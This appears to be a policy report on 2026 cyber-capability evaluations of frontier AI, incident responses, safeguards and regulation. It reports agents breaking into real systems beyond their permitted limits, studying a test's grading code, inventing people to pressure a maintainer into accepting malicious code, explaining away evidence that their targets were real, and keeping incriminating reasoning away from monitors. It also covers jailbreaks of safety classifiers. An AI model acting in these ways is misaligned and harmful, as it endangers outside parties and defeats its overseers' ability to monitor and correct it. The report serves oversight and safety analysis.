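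OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test included 198 tasks, about 22% of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The break-in did not raise most of the agents' scores, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted.

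OpenAI also faults its own oversight. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

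OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring whenever it tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training its models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is broken or impossible.

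AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Its testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

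AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had started, because the test had no live monitoring of its own.

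*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face incident. The timing supports the critics. AISI says open access was common practice and an acceptable risk with earlier models, but concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

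AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three changes with support from the NCSC. Testers now have to justify internet access, which AISI used to grant by default. AISI also monitors tests as they run, and it has reassessed how it designs them, including checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that most testing could resume that week.

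Other incidents happened simply because someone had left the internet connected by mistake. OpenAI (2026) describes a test run by Irregular in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional. Anthropic found four incidents of its own in tests built by a single outside partner, and some did real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

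Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures, because the testers had told the models that they had no internet access and the models kept describing their targets as simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet but tended to explain that evidence away. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about AISI's incident. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

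Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often for testers to rely on them to avoid harm. In one of Anthropic's simulated repeats, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

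Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, testers should keep the internet off by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and have a live monitor that can end a run. They should also state the limits of the exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

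These precautions make the tests somewhat less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for an attacker. Testers can make up some of the difference by supplying the tools in advance. They should also report runs that a monitor stopped separately from runs in which the model failed, or a model that broke the rules will look less capable than it is.

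Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. That is easy for an exercise with a planted weakness, but not for a range like Zero Energy, which has none. Tests of the limits of a model's ability will often include tasks that may be impossible, which are the most likely to lead an agent to act outside the permitted bounds. The safety of such tests depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

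### Risks to participants

Models made many false claims in the *Science* study of political persuasion. Participants in such studies may remember some of the claims long after forgetting where they heard them.

Researchers normally obtain informed consent by explaining what a study involves and what could go wrong, and people are free to decline or leave. In a persuasion study, this explanation can affect the results, because people who know that a chatbot has instructions to change their minds may resist it more. Researchers can warn participants that they will discuss politics with an AI that may be wrong, without saying which side it will argue for. But the targets of a real influence operation get no warning, so each detail researchers disclose makes the experiment less realistic. Consent must also be voluntary, and employees may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer,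 such as Meta's hacking trial.

After the study, researchers debrief participants by explaining its real purpose and correcting anything false. This was fairly easy in Google DeepMind's finance and health experiments because the funds and supplements were imaginary. A chatbot's false claims are much harder to correct because they differ between conversations. A person or another model would have to check each transcript and send each participant their own corrections. Even then, a correction often weakens a false belief without removing it.

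Debriefing also interferes with measuring how long persuasion lasts. If researchers correct people straight away, a survey a month later measures the persuasion and the correction together. If they wait, participants may spend the month believing something untrue. Waiting is easier to justify for an imaginary local dispute than for a vaccine, but people may care less about the imaginary dispute and change their minds more easily.

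Before a study starts, an ethics committee weighs its risks to participants against its likely value. This review protects outsiders less well, because under American federal rules the committee should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Those effects are much of the worry about publishing research on uplift. The rules also apply mainly to federally funded research, so a company that pays for a study of its own model may not have to consult a committee. A cautious committee can also make a study less realistic, for example by ruling out deception or topics that people care about deeply.

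Participants in a cyber trial may learn to attack computers. Ordinary security courses teach many of the same skills, so a single session probably adds little danger, but the danger grows the more a chatbot helps novices become capable intruders. Researchers can screen out people who seem likely to misuse what they learn, although this makes the sample less like real attackers. They can also use closed practice networks, which protect outsiders when participants stray out of bounds, as many did in Yu and colleagues' trial.

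Simulated users remove the risk to participants, but they can't show what a real person would come to believe. Harmless stand-in tasks let researchers study real people, though success on these tasks doesn't always predict success on the harmful ones they replace.

### How much to publish

Detailed reports of dangerous abilities can help attackers, but outsiders can't check a report that leaves out the details. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that much red-teaming is done privately and reaches the public only as a short summary in a system card. The summaries rarely include a baseline, and they give so little detail about the method that hardly anyone could repeat the work. A reader may learn that experts found a model's help worrying without learning what they asked it.

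Developers and institutes have some good reasons to withhold details. When OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it had told the maker of the affected software about the flaw but held back the details while the investigation continued. AISI did not name the open-source project or its maintainer in the public account of its own incident. Anthropic was more open about Mythos 5 and the malicious package, and released the transcript so others could study it.

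Testers also have reason to keep their tasks and marking schemes private, because a public test is easier for a model to cheat on. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident found the paper and code for ExploitGym online and studied how the test checked answers. The published code also made it easy to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. However, keeping a test private makes it harder for other researchers to check.

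Evaluators can publish some details of a trial without helping attackers, such as how many people took part, which tools the control group had, which version of the model participants used and how wide the confidence interval was. Anthropic, for example, could safely have published the number of participants in its Claude Sonnet 4 trial, but it didn't. Safety and openness conflict only when a detail is both dangerous and needed to check the results, such as the exact steps that count as success in making a pathogen.

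For these cases, Vaccaro and colleagues propose confidential registration. Researchers would submit their plan to a national body such as AISI before collecting any data. The body would store the plan with restricted access and arrange an independent review of the method. Approved auditors could later check whether the researchers had changed their measure of success after seeing the results. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but the body could at least announce whether the researchers had followed their plan.

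Under the proposal, AISI may be reluctant to criticise companies' plans because it relies on their goodwill. A store of detailed plans for testing weapons-related abilities would also attract thieves.

Another option is to let outsiders inspect the evidence in private and publish their conclusions, but the value of this depends heavily on the terms. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the warning signs in May or most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

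Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its review of the four incidents. The review initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Wider access also means more people could leak or lose something dangerous. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on the views of 39 experts to work out how to provide such access securely. Google supported the work.

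The review helped Anthropic before METR had published anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

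## What happens after a model crosses a threshold?

Developers accept the risks of testing because the results help them decide what to do with a model. But so far, even very alarming results have not kept a model's abilities off the market for long. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and released the model two days later. The two cases differed mainly in how far each company trusted its safeguards at the time.

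### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic reasoned that Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws would help people who repair software, but could also speed up attacks if everyone had access to the model. It therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations may use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy as low.

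The restriction gave defenders time, though perhaps not much, to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's first network range, was publicly available by June, but with its own safeguards.

### One model, two products

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level ability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Two months later, it decided that it did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two versions on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. The stated danger was that the model could make malicious users more capable.

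Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. In the September version, a first check reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Flagged requests usually go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters broadly enough to catch many harmless requests too, and at first sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

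Anthropic released Fable 5 based on tests of these safeguards. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely, but not to make them impossible.

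### What can a user still get?

A test with the safeguards off measures what a model could add to a person's abilities. Once the safeguards are back on, the developer needs to know what that person can still get from it. An invented example shows how different the answers can be. Suppose novices break into 1% of test networks with ordinary tools, 10% with an older model and 60% with a new one. The developer adds filters that send 95% of attempts to the older model and miss the other 5%. The novices' success rate is then:

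0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%

The new model's uplift ratio falls from 6 to 1.25 relative to the older model, but it is still 12.5 relative to ordinary tools because the older model already helped a lot. The average is also misleading if one person has a bypass that always works, since that person would succeed in 60% of attempts.

In the clearest published result of this kind, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than the older Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's filters had in effect routed the cyber tests to Opus 4.8.

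That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks Anthropic tested, but it only compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 itself would help a novice. Anthropic also lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, where users presumably do benefit from the newer model. Finding a flaw can be the first step in attacking the code as well as in fixing it. The conclusion also depends on the filters, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible to get past.

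### The June suspension

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the American government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. The government was acting on a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

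The dispute that followed was partly about uplift. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass had defeated a filter but given attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The government was less reassured, and a senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the controls on how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release.

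Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this output was harmless, but weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole, because a method that produces something harmless might produce something worse after a few changes. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for what it called "certain trusted partners". The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. This order makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than the filters.

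Anthropic has since proposed that companies score each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first is close to the uplift that remains after safeguards. But Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, so the same jailbreak would score lower as those models improved.

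### Releasing a Critical model

The Critical rating meant that OpenAI had to protect Astra during development as well as before release. OpenAI was worried that people would use Astra for attacks, and that Astra would attack something without anyone asking it to. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept certain larger runs for future versions on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

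OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Astra refuses more requests from accounts that look risky. Whenever it uses tools, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions and can stop the task. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

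OpenAI tested Astra's own conduct by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The monitor, one of the safeguards that justified the release, relies partly on that reasoning, so it may work less well on Astra than on the weaker model before it.

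OpenAI's announcement is less informative about how much help with cyberattacks an ordinary user can still get. The benchmark scores are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. The refusal rate on jailbreak attempts measures how often the model declined, not how much its other answers would help an attacker. OpenAI could run the same cyber tasks on the default product and publish the score beside the one for unrestricted access.

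### When the weights are public

All three decisions depended on the developer keeping the weights private, since a company can't enforce such limits on an open-weight model. AISI points out that open-weight models also have benefits, because users can run them privately, adapt them to their own work and do safety research that requires access to the weights. But publishing a dangerous model creates a risk that nobody can reverse.

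In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on the 23rd, found K3 well below the leading closed models but above GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

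On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so through an average of 20. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network.

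K3 also finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The four publicly released models that had done this before were closed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. K3 is unreliable at one success in ten, but someone running it privately can keep trying, and Moonshot can't revoke their access.

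AISI earlier estimated that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two comparisons. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks, and Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on AISI's ranges. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer ranges than tasks. K3 fits the estimate fairly well. It completed an average of 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, completed with the same number of tokens.

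AISI treats this gap as preparation time for defenders. If the gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra should appear roughly between January and early April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone any improvements since. The actual gap might also be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

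### The marginal risk argument

*Marginal risk* is the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. If ten free models can write a convincing phishing email, an eleventh adds almost no risk, however harmful the email. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it showed that older models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done.

The argument is sound, but the result depends heavily on which models count as available. GLM-5.2 is a better comparison for K3 than the leading closed models, since anyone could already run it privately. K3 took an attack six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, so it did add risk. It seems to add little compared with the closed models, which are far more capable, but attackers can't use those freely because their developers filter requests and can close accounts.

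Small additions also accumulate. Suppose novices succeed in 1% of attacks, and each of the next twelve releases raises that by two points. Every developer could truthfully claim to have made little difference, yet novices would then succeed 25% of the time. The fixed baselines that Google DeepMind and OpenAI use avoid this problem, but they attribute to a new model harm that would happen without it. Developers could report uplift over both a fixed baseline and the best model already available without restrictions. The first would measure how dangerous AI has become, and the second how much harm one company could prevent by withholding its model.

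Filters on a closed model are limited for the same reason. Once an open-weight model can do what the filters block, determined attackers will use that model instead, while the filters will still block defenders' legitimate requests. Restrictions on a closed model are therefore most useful in the months before an equivalent open-weight model appears.

### Who should decide?

Developers made the decisions about all these models under rules they had written themselves. The June suspension showed that the American government could overrule them, but it didn't show what standard the government used. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

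In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It objects that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

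Others want government, rather than companies, to set the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many other organisations asked for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Two days before the letter, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws.

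By December, three more serious proposals were before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How it would control them |
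|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, with power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By AISI's estimate, open-weight models could match today's closed ones in that time and then improve for almost another year.

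A regulator would also need tests that can support its decisions. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for federal regulation for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It warned that Congress might remove state laws before anything was ready to replace them. The December bills avoid that danger but would still need those evaluation methods. AISI's hardest cyber range stayed useful for only one round of testing, so a standard that named a particular test could be useless before it took effect. American approval rules would also not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China.

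### Models that stay inside the company

By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

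The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common each view is or which test results it is based on, and the companies' replies don't settle either question. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Anthropic's point is strong. Keeping a model inside the company prevents novices from using it, but does not prevent a thief from stealing the weights or an employee from misusing it. It also does not stop the model from acting on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Outside defenders cannot use the model either, unless the company sets up something like Project Glasswing.

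Rules that apply only at release would miss much of this danger. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before a company uses it internally, whereas the MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would require approval before a company releases one. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
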